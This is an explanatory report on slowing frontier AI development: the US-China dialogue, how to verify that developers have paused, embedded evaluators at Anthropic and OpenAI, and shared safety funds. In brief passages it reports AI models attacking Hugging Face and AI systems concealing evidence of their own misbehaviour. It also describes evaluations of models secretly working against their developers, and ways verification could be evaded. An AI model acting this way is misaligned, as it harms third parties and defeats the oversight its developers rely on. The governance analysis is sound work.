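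The Chinese State Council published nearly the same wording the next day, with "AI" in place of "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

These texts require each side to help set up the channel and keep talking. Neither side has promised to report incidents, to report them by a deadline, or to respond to a report, and neither has said what counts as an incident. Bessent added in November that the channel was for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). By 17 November nobody had said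 publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that risked setting off a nuclear weapon. An equivalent duty for AI would be harder to keep. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. If they had attacked a Chinese bank instead, the US government would have had nothing to report for most of that time. A government may also choose not to report an incident, because doing so would reveal to a rival which of its systems failed and perhaps which weaknesses those systems exploited.

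The channel could still be valuable, because a swarm of runaway agents can look like a deliberate attack by the state it came from, and a quick message might prevent retaliation. The channel would make accidents less dangerous without slowing anyone's research.

Whether the dialogue can lead to more depends partly on who takes part. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng run it as part of their trade talks and had held a first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. In both governments, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the people who know how to test models often have no power to regulate them, and the officials who have that power cannot judge the tests. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, nevertheless urged both sides to raise loss of control at the September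 session and to begin discussing a slower pace. It thought a treaty was out of reach but that the two sides would lose little by trying.

### The case against a state binding itself

The most common objection to such agreements is that the United States would lose its lead. Amodei wants a slower pace but writes that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bessent has said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. If they are right, even a small chance that a treaty puts China ahead could outweigh the treaty's safety benefits.

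In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that having a slightly better model for a few months is not military domination, which also depends on factories, energy and alliances, among other things. If AI did become powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. This is a good answer to people who treat any lead as decisive, but it is weaker against those who expect AI to speed up AI research, since a lead of a few months could then become a very large advantage.

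Lifland replies that the American lead is far too short. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slower development, and on that estimate no purely American plan works. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless they enforced it worldwide. Anyone who thinks safety needs only a few more months can reasonably prefer to keep the lead and use up part of it by slowing down.

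A second fear is that China would sign and then cheat in secret. American officials may also suspect that the United States would comply more faithfully, because its employees and journalists can expose violations more easily. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact does not need trust if it sets shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Scher and colleagues add that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide. This holds only while training needs that many chips, and they accept that better methods could undermine the agreement. The eight-month calculation suggests that how soon inspectors could detect a violation matters more than whether they would eventually detect it.

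Rivals could also abuse a treaty without formally breaking it. Inspectors may learn trade and military secrets, a risk that Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Their draft would let the coalition disrupt a forbidden project if necessary, and a government could use that power as a pretext to attack a competitor. A state that is behind might join, catch up while the leader pauses, and then leave. These dangers are reasons to keep inspection rights narrow and make enforcement decisions jointly, though a council in which the United States and China each had a veto would let either block action against its own violations.

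China also has reasons to doubt American commitments. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, after international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance, and no president can fully bind the next. A treaty with the Senate's consent would be somewhat harder to abandon than a summit statement, as would a treaty under which American chips were already in monitored facilities.

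For these reasons, few people propose that either state take on the whole obligation at once. Scher and colleagues include a staged version of their agreement that builds up from small steps, as Schelling recommended for promises that no court will enforce. People disagree about what should come first. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly for leverage in negotiations, and to speed up work on technology for verifying an agreement. Lifland wants the United States to pause first. More leverage would help if China plans to race whatever happens. If China is racing mainly because it expects the United States to, a bigger American push would confirm its fears. A short pause would help show which is true without giving up much, provided that each side could see what the other was doing.

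## Checking that others have slowed down

Anthropic expects to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same. A conditional promise like this works only as well as each side can check whether the other has complied. A developer that can't check must either treat the condition as unmet and carry on, or slow down on trust and risk being the only one to do so. Without checks, a developer could also benefit from its rivals slowing down while continuing at full speed itself.

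### How soon a breach must come to light

Suppose the five developers in the running example choose every month whether to pause. If all five pause, each gets 3.5 a month. If one secretly carries on while the others pause, it gets 6 a month until they find out. The others then resume as well, and everyone gets 0 from then on.

A payoff next month is worth less to a developer than the same payoff today. Let *d* be today's value of a payoff of 1 next month, so that a payoff of 1 in two months is worth *d*². Keeping the pause for good is then worth

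3.5 + 3.5*d* + 3.5*d*² + … = 3.5 / (1 − *d*).

If rivals discover a breach after one month, the cheat gets 6 once and nothing more. Keeping the pause is at least as good if 3.5 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 6, so *d* must be at least 2.5/6, or about 0.42. If discovery takes two months, the cheat gets 6 + 6*d*, and the condition becomes 3.5 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 6 + 6*d*. This simplifies to *d*² ≥ 2.5/6, so *d* must be at least 0.65. With a six-month lag, *d* must be at least 0.86.

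Even a patient developer can have a low *d* if it thinks the race may end. If it sees a 10% chance each month that somebody wins for good, *d* is at most 0.9, and its rivals have to discover a breach within eight months to deter it. If it sees a 20% chance, they have three months. Checks therefore need to become faster as decisive capabilities get closer.

Inspections can deter cheating even if they sometimes miss it. When *d* is 0.9, a chance of discovery of about 8% a month is enough. But if inspectors also have a 5% chance each month of wrongly accusing an honest developer, and a false accusation also ends the pause, the value of complying falls from 35 to about 24. The chance of discovery then has to be about 17% a month.

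### What inspectors can observe

Large data centres are hard to hide because their cooling equipment looks different from that of other buildings. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), analysts can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts in satellite images. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has located 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Images can show that a site is growing, but not what its chips are doing, and a developer that pauses training will normally keep serving its customers.

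*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors use cloud providers' allocation logs and bills to calculate how much computing each customer has done. They would multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% for 30 days, perform about 10²⁵ operations. If a developer's total across all providers is below an agreed limit, the developer cannot have trained a model above that limit on rented chips. A total above the limit does not prove that it did, since serving customers also uses computing power. Providers would report twice a year, which may suit export controls but is slow for a pause, because a breach could go unreported for six months.

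Chip shipments show who could train a large model in future. Tracking them is feasible because production is concentrated. Only three companies, for example, make the fast memory that the chips need. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. But a developer can keep buying chips while keeping its promise to pause, or break that promise using chips it already has.

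Training records are better evidence of whether a particular run has started or stopped. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that developers disclose in advance a run's dates, location, computing power, data and expected capability. These figures should be consistent, because researchers can roughly predict a model's ability from its computing power and data. A mismatch gives a government reason to ask questions. Staff records can also show whether researchers have moved from capability work to safety work, as Anthropic says some of its staff are doing, though the same research can serve both purposes. All these records have to be authentic. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and therefore wanted developers to protect their monitoring tools.

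If a developer breaks a promise to delay a release, everyone knows the same day. But outsiders can infer almost nothing about training or internal use from the absence of a release. When Musk endorsed a slower pace in September, he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

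Whistleblowers can report on any of these activities, including work that leaves no physical trace. If 100 people know of a secret training run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given month, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With ten people it is just under 10%, still above the 8% in the calculation. But colleagues share loyalties and fears, so their decisions are not independent and the true chance could be much lower.

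Algorithmic progress is the hardest thing to check. Researchers can use small experiments that look like any other use of a few chips to find a better training method, which then makes every later training run more productive. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its research limits. Research is also hard to check during a voluntary pause. Inspectors could confirm that Anthropic kept to its pretraining delay throughout and still not know how far its research had advanced. A cap on the share of computing power that goes to capability research would target that progress more directly, but somebody inside the company would have to check how it classifies each experiment.

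### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that embedded evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He called them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Altman said that day that OpenAI would do the same.

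The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who could publish what. As recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control because they feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

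Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly say whether it thinks they were justified.

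METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Accenture, which Anthropic chose in September as its first embedded evaluator, does not fit the independence condition well. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories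 they assess.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, all for short pilots:

- *Apollo Research* has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- *METR* is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- *Transluce* has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
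- *Goodfire* is studying the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but says the access is nothing like an employee's. The evaluators cannot use OpenAI's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks only for an outside auditor or evaluator.

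The most important criticism, for a pause, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If OpenAI announced another pause, these evaluators might happen to see whether it was real, but nobody has asked them to find out. METR is better placed at Anthropic because it can report on the company's practices and has access to the people who would know whether a run had started. But without knowing the architecture, METR would find it harder to judge how much Anthropic's methods had improved in the meantime. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share it when the matter is important enough.

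### The precedent of bank supervisors

Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners. Regulators station examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than outsiders do, and its failure would hurt people who never dealt with it. The examiners read internal records, question staff and follow the same bank long enough to notice changes.

Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot refuse its examiners or choose friendlier ones, and it must by law give them the records they ask for. American national banks pay for their supervision through compulsory fees, so they cannot reward lenient examiners by rehiring them. An AI developer can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become inconvenient. But American bank examiners must keep most of their findings secret, while METR can publish its findings, which matters when competitors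 need reassurance.

The number of reviewers also matters. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. This is a serious problem for a general audit but a much smaller one for checking whether a single large training run has begun.

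Even good access does not guarantee that anyone will act on what evaluators find. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Evaluators at an AI company cannot order it to do anything, so a pause also needs somebody who will act on their reports.

### Checking a rival state

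A government can check on companies in its own country by demanding records, questioning employees under oath, protecting whistleblowers and prosecuting companies that lie. Checking on a rival country is harder because its government, which controls the local police and courts, may be breaking the rules itself and may regard a whistleblower as a spy. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that a state can use without permission, such as satellite images, from those that need the other side to grant access.

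Koopmanschap and Barten say that verification between states has three parts: monitoring chips in known facilities, ensuring that new chips go to such facilities, and finding chips that are already elsewhere. They consider the first two technically feasible, since governments can if necessary switch off a monitored site or halt the few factories that make the chips. The third will fail first, because as better methods reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model, the sites that inspectors have to find become smaller and more numerous. The eight proposals for international agreements that they compared focus most on the first part.

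Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for ways to check a state that is determined to hide a violation, without exposing its models, data and code. They describe six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The other three depend on equipment:

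- *Security features in the chips* would record what each chip does. They could reveal the most, but each state would have to trust the chips' makers.
- *Network taps* would copy the data that passes between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the work the developer declared. Both sides would first vet the devices.
- *Sensors* would measure physical signs such as power use, from which inspectors could estimate how much computing a site had done. On separate, physically secured chips, they would also rerun parts of the declared work. If the declared work is genuine and accounts for the whole estimate, no large secret run can have taken place there.

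Older inspection regimes are only partly useful here. Nuclear inspectors combine material accounts, site visits, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Financial regulators track money through the banks that handle it, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no intermediary handles the computing that a company does on its own premises.

### Which methods are ready

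| Method | Stage in late 2026 | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and other intelligence | In use | Better coverage of smaller sites |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Usable with little preparation | Evidence that they work against a secretive state |
| Audits of cloud providers' records | Proposed for early use | A reporting duty, and a way for providers to pool records |
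| Embedded evaluators | Pilots at two American developers | Legal backing, wider access and more staff |
| Security features in chips | Some versions already common | Designs that both sides trust; perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Design on paper | Working devices and trusted computers for the analysis |
| Power sensors | Early laboratory measurements | Tests on whole data centres and tamper-proof enclosures |

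There are few firm dates for when verification equipment will be ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls its estimates of development times rough because the field is new. Baker and colleagues give no date in their summary, and say that readiness depends on money, pilot projects and attempts to defeat the equipment. They expect inspected parties to be able to get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until research has advanced substantially.

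Progress has been slow since their July 2025 paper, given that months matter in this field. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offered a schematic design for a network device in June 2026. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reported measurements of the current supplied to a single Nvidia H200. A pause that began in early 2027 would therefore have to rely on people and records. That could work between American companies, because the US government can punish those that falsify records. The US and Chinese governments would have to rely mostly on intelligence, which can find a large new data centre but may take too long to establish its purpose.

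### What openness costs

Access that reveals a broken commitment can also expose trade secrets. Competitors can use the start date of a training run to predict when a new model will arrive, and the run's size to estimate roughly how good the model will be and what it cost. Details of a developer's security can help a thief. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

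Developers can limit these drawbacks by controlling who learns what. Belfield suggests publishing only what the public needs to know, such as whether security is adequate, and giving the details to the developer's own government. This should also avoid the antitrust problem of competitors exchanging plans privately. METR keeps its team at Anthropic separate from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. According to the Reuters report in The Indian Express, the companies have also discussed sending employees to watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The first measure could discourage staff from speaking freely, and the second would make it harder to compare one developer's pause with another's.

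If *d* is 0.8 in the example and breaches take six months to discover, developers gain by cheating, so the pause collapses and everyone gets 0. Monthly inspection would preserve the pause even if the openness it requires cut each developer's monthly payoff from 3.5 to as little as 0.7. But leaks take an advantage from the leader and give it to the developers behind, so the developer whose pause matters most has the strongest reason to object to inspection.

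The stakes are higher between the United States and China, because a stolen model could end the American lead that the inspections were supposed to let Washington give up safely. This is a good reason to keep foreign inspectors away from model weights and architecture, but a weaker reason to withhold the dates, locations and total computing power of training runs. Those details reveal much less, and they are most of what a rival needs to know that a large run has stopped.

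## Shared funds, levies and liability pools

Preparing for and responding to dangerous AI capabilities involves three kinds of cost. Standing costs recur every year, whether or not anybody breaks a promise. They include pay for evaluators, satellite analysts, engineers who build tamper-proof sensors, and the people who run routine tests and safety research. Emergency costs arise when a dangerous capability appears, such as the cost of investigating it, patching systems and rebuilding damaged ones. The third cost is the income a developer loses while it pauses.

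Standing costs are the easiest to share because payers can agree on a budget in advance, check the invoices and all use the results without leaving less for each other. Emergency costs can also be checked against receipts, but nobody knows beforehand how large they will be or when they will fall due, and after an accident everyone else can argue that whoever caused it should pay.

Lost income is the hardest cost to measure, because nobody can observe sales that did not happen. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $40 billion postpones a product for six weeks. If the product would have raised sales by 10%, the company loses about $460 million. If it would have raised them by 3%, the loss is about $140 million, and some customers may simply buy later. The company knows more than anyone about its likely sales, and it has an incentive to claim the higher figure. One such claim could also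 use up half of a large annual fund. Compensation for firms that pause therefore needs its own rules, but a fund for standing costs can be set up before those rules are settled.

### Dividing $900 million a year

Suppose three payers, which could be states or companies, want a fund of $900 million a year for testing, safety research and verification. They need a cost-sharing rule, which is a formula for each payer's share of the bill. The last three columns are in millions of dollars.

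| Payer | Share of income | Share of frontier computing power | Equal shares | Income shares | Computing shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% | 300 | 540 | 675 |
| B | 30% | 20% | 300 | 270 | 180 |
| C | 10% | 5% | 300 | 90 | 45 |

Equal shares need no data, but they are hard to defend when the payers are so unequal. C would pay $30 million for each percentage point of income it holds, and A only $5 million. With income shares, everyone pays the same proportion of their income. With computing shares, those best placed to create the danger pay the most. Computing seems the fairest basis for funding testing and verification, which would hardly be necessary without frontier computing. Income is a better basis for funding safety research, since the results protect people who own no chips.

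National income is fairly easy to measure, and no government would shrink its economy to save money on a fund of this size. Company income is harder to measure, because a firm like Google earns money from AI inside products that predate AI. Computing power is harder still. Epoch AI has traced only about 78% of the world's frontier chips to their owners. If A hid a fifth of its computing power, its bill would fall from $675 million to about $635 million, and B and C would pay the difference, which would give them a reason to look for the hidden chips.

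A would not gain much by hiding chips, though. $900 million a year, spread over the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counts, comes to about $45 per chip. That is too little to slow anyone down, since one of these chips can cost $30,000.

Whether a payer does better by leaving depends on what the fund is worth to it and on what the others do next. Suppose each dollar in the fund prevents $2 of harm, and the benefit falls on the payers in proportion to income. The whole fund is then worth $1,080 million to A, $540 million to B and $180 million to C. If it would collapse without any one of them, each compares that benefit with its own bill:

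| Payer | Net gain, equal shares | Net gain, income shares | Net gain, computing shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 780 | 540 | 405 |
| B | 240 | 270 | 360 |
| C | −120 | 90 | 135 |

C leaves under equal shares. Everyone stays under the other two rules.

If the others would carry on with a smaller fund, however, B and C both do better by leaving under all three rules, because each dollar they contribute brings B only 60 cents of benefit and C only 20 cents. A gets $1.20 for each dollar and keeps paying, like the large member in Olson's account of groups. By leaving, B gains $108 million and C gains $72 million under income shares, or $72 million and $36 million under computing shares. To keep them in, the fund needs either a penalty larger than those gains or a rule that it closes if any member leaves. The closure rule works only if A would really let the fund close.

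Computing shares charge the most to the payer with the most chips, which may also be the least convinced that chips are dangerous. If A thought the fund was worth only half as much, or $540 million, it would refuse to pay $675 million and would see no gain in paying $540 million. If A's share were capped at half the budget, it would pay $450 million, and B and C would split the rest by income, paying $337.5 million and $112.5 million. All three would then gain, though B and C would pay more than under either income or computing shares. The United Nations makes a similar concession by capping the American share of its regular budget at 22%.

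### Assessed contributions: the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The members of the ozone treaty set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to pay the extra costs developing countries face in giving up the gases the treaty restricts. All the members negotiate a budget every three years, and a formula divides it into yearly bills for the richer members. The formula starts from each payer's share of the UN budget, leaves the United States at 22% and scales up the others until the total reaches 100%. Germany's UN share of about 6.1% becomes 10.4%. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*, the 2024–2026 budget was $965 million, of which $525.6 million was new money. The United States owed $38.5 million a year, Japan $23.8 million and Germany $18.1 million.

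China is not on the list of payers because the treaty classes it as a developing country that can receive support. An AI fund that copied the list would not require China to pay, although it has the most AI computing capacity after the United States.

No court collects the contributions. The pressure to pay comes from reputation and from a treaty provision that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on the promised help. If rich countries leave the fund empty, developing countries have an excuse to keep using the gases. This pressure has worked imperfectly. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII*, a status note from the fund's early years, lists 22% of the contributions for 1991–1996 as outstanding. More than half of that was for 1996, but about 12% was still missing for 1991–1993. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVI/37*, from 2004, records that some countries that owed contributions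 had never paid or had paid less than one year's bill.

The treaty succeeded anyway, with help from its trade restrictions. Its members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

The latest round of bargaining went less smoothly. On 7 November 2026, after talks that ran into the early hours, the members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029. Only $360 million of that is new money, almost a third less than in the previous three years. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion was needed, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, so the budget covers 41% to 57% of that.

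Several donors thought the estimate was too high. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) reports that Australia and the United States objected that the last budget had far exceeded what recipients needed, while China, Indonesia and others wanted the fund to match the panel's figures. The spending record partly supports the donors. According to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025), a year-end review, the fund's committee approved $138.2 million of projects that year, less than half of one year's share of the $965 million. But money can also go unspent because poor countries take a long time to prepare projects, in which case they would still need it later.

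Three-year budgets can arrive late. IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* reports that, because of the pandemic, members did not settle the $540 million budget for 2021–2023 until July 2022, halfway through the period. In frontier AI, the problem a budget was meant to address could change completely in eighteen months.

The fund is also one of the few common pools that pay for lost income. Under rules described by the Multilateral Fund (2025), it can cover both lost profit and compensation for workers when a company shuts a plant that makes hydrofluorocarbons, a family of greenhouse gases. For factories that use the gases, it caps support by weight, for example at $13.76 per kilogram in domestic refrigeration. Accountants can estimate a chemical plant's lost profit from its production record and a market price, neither of which exists for an AI model that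 hasn't finished training.

### Levies on companies that receive oil

When a tanker spills oil, the owner's insurer pays first, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay for damage above that limit. The main one, the 1992 Fund, brings the total available for a spill to 203 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or roughly $280 million. A Supplementary Fund offers more to states that join it. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* lists 122 member states in the 1992 Fund and 33 in the Supplementary Fund.

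The money comes from companies, which pay a levy per tonne if they receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year. The amount a country's companies pay therefore depends on its oil imports, not its wealth. IOPC Funds' *Contributing oil received 2024* (2026) lists India first with 17.27% of the total, followed by Japan with 9.95% and South Korea with 9.83%.

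The levy varies with the year's accidents. In November 2025 the member states decided to collect £34.5 million, according to the International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*. Of this, £8 million was for the general fund and the rest was for claims from three incidents, the *Bow Jubail*, the *Marine Honour* and the *Princess Empress*. The total levy averages about 2.4 pence per tonne of oil at 2024 volumes, too little for an importer to consider moving its business elsewhere.

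The fund invoices each company directly, so governments usually don't have to approve public money for the payment. A government pays only if it has volunteered to (IOPC Funds, 2025). However, the fund cannot bill a company if the government has not reported that company's oil imports. *Unreported oil* (IOPC Funds, 2026) lists Iran, Iraq and Nigeria among the states with reports missing for 2024. The member states have therefore adopted a policy that allows the fund to withhold compensation when a state or its companies fail to report or pay.

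Another possible free rider is a coastal state that imports hardly any oil but would claim after a spill. Every member of the Supplementary Fund therefore pays as if it received at least one million tonnes of oil, according to that fund's edition of *Contributing oil received 2024* (2026). Ten states fell below the minimum in 2024, but they owed nothing because there was no levy that year. Shipowners and oil companies have also agreed to split the cost of claims roughly equally. If a ten-yearly review finds that either group has borne more than 60% of the total, they have to correct the imbalance. The next review is due in 2026.

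The oil spill compensation funds have handled more than 150 spills since 1978, but their limits have sometimes been far too low. After the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, about €171.5 million was available, and claims so far exceeded this that the 1992 Fund initially paid only 15% of each established loss. The Supplementary Fund opened in 2005 in response to spills of that size.

A levy per chip would be the nearest equivalent for AI. Chips are at least as traceable as cargoes of oil, and data centre operators could pay without their governments passing a new budget every year. But states would first have to report the chips honestly. The oil-spill funds also offer little guidance on how to collect from the two countries that hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, because the United States is not a member and China takes part only for Hong Kong.

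### Retrospective premiums on nuclear reactors

The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation for accidents at American nuclear plants. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance, which costs a single-reactor site an average of about $1.1 million a year. If damage to the public exceeds $500 million, every operator in the country owes a retrospective premium, which is due only after an accident. The maximum is about $158 million per reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. With 95 reactors in the pool, these premiums could raise about $15 billion. If a court finds that damage might exceed the insurance and premiums combined, up to 5% could be added to each operator's bill. Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond that.

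Reactor operators pay because the NRC makes participation a condition of their licence. It also requires them to show that they could find the money. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the charge is the same for every reactor of 100 megawatts or more, so it does not depend on how well a plant is run.

The first layer worked well in its main test. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom returned what they had not spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well below the $140 million then available. No accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how smoothly $158 million could be collected for each of the 95 reactors. The law also spreads the payments out at about $25 million per reactor per year, so full payment would take more than six years.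 Compensation after the 2011 Fukushima disaster has cost several times the $15 billion that the second layer would raise.

### Why the money has to be ready in advance

Premiums that arrive over six years can compensate victims, but they come too slowly to stop an accident from spreading. Two funds for disease outbreaks show how much a fund's effectiveness depends on who releases the money and what evidence they require.

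The World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which was mainly insurance, in 2017. Investors bought $320 million of bonds and insurers took on another $105 million of risk in return for regular payments, which donors, chiefly Japan and Germany, helped to fund. The riskier bonds paid more than 11% a year. If an outbreak met the conditions of a formula in the contracts, the money would go to poor countries, and otherwise investors would get it back.

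For Ebola, the formula required at least 250 deaths, including at least 20 in a second country. The epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, almost all of them in that country, so the insurance paid nothing. The facility's only help was about $61 million from a smaller cash reserve that officials could release at their discretion.

For a coronavirus, the formula required, among other things, that 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began and that cases were still growing fast enough. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The outbreak met the insurance conditions on 17 April, after well over 100,000 deaths. The payout was $195.84 million for 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The World Bank closed the facility in 2021.

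Investors wanted a formula of this kind because they needed numbers that no government could manipulate. Easier payouts would also have cost the donors more in interest. But deaths are a late sign of an outbreak, and a district's need for help doesn't depend on whether the disease has crossed a border. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the bonds were "designed to fail", since money is most useful while an outbreak is still small.

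WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies, which member states created in 2015 after the slow response to Ebola in West Africa, relies instead on the judgment of WHO officials, who can release up to $500,000 within 24 hours. They released $1 million on 8 May 2018, the day the Congolese government declared an Ebola outbreak. They had released about $9 million for COVID-19 by early February 2020, more than two months before the World Bank's insurance paid. When WHO declared an emergency over mpox on 14 August 2024, it had already released $1.45 million. These are small sums, and the fund depends on donors to refill it. Officials who can act within a day will also sometimes pay for an outbreak that would have died out anyway, but at $500,000 each, these mistakes cost little.

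An AI emergency fund would face the same choice on a shorter timescale. Hugging Face announced the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. A fund that waited until someone established the cause, or until losses passed a set amount, would have paid nothing while Hugging Face was rebuilding its systems. An official with a small reserve could have paid for outside help on the first day. Larger payments could follow once a panel had reviewed the evidence, and whoever was found responsible could then repay the fund.

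### What AI has so far

In September 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Venice at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their statement called AI safety a global public good and asked states, companies and philanthropists to pay for a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. The funds were to grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. The statement did not specify the fraction or how much each contributor would owe. Participants at a 2023 meeting in the series had asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

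Two joint funds exist, and both are voluntary:

- *The AI Safety Fund.* The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, announced this fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists. It pays independent researchers, for example to develop tests for dangerous capabilities.
- *The Alignment Project.* The UK's AI Security Institute started it in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Partners include the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI added £5.6 million, and by February 2026 the total had reached about £27 million, or roughly $36 million.

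Together the two joint funds come to about $46 million over several years. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, over a hundred times as much. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each told investors early in 2026 to expect more than $100 billion of capital spending that year. Much of that pays for data centres that serve customers, so it overstates spending on new capabilities, but no reasonable adjustment would bring it near the size of the joint funds.

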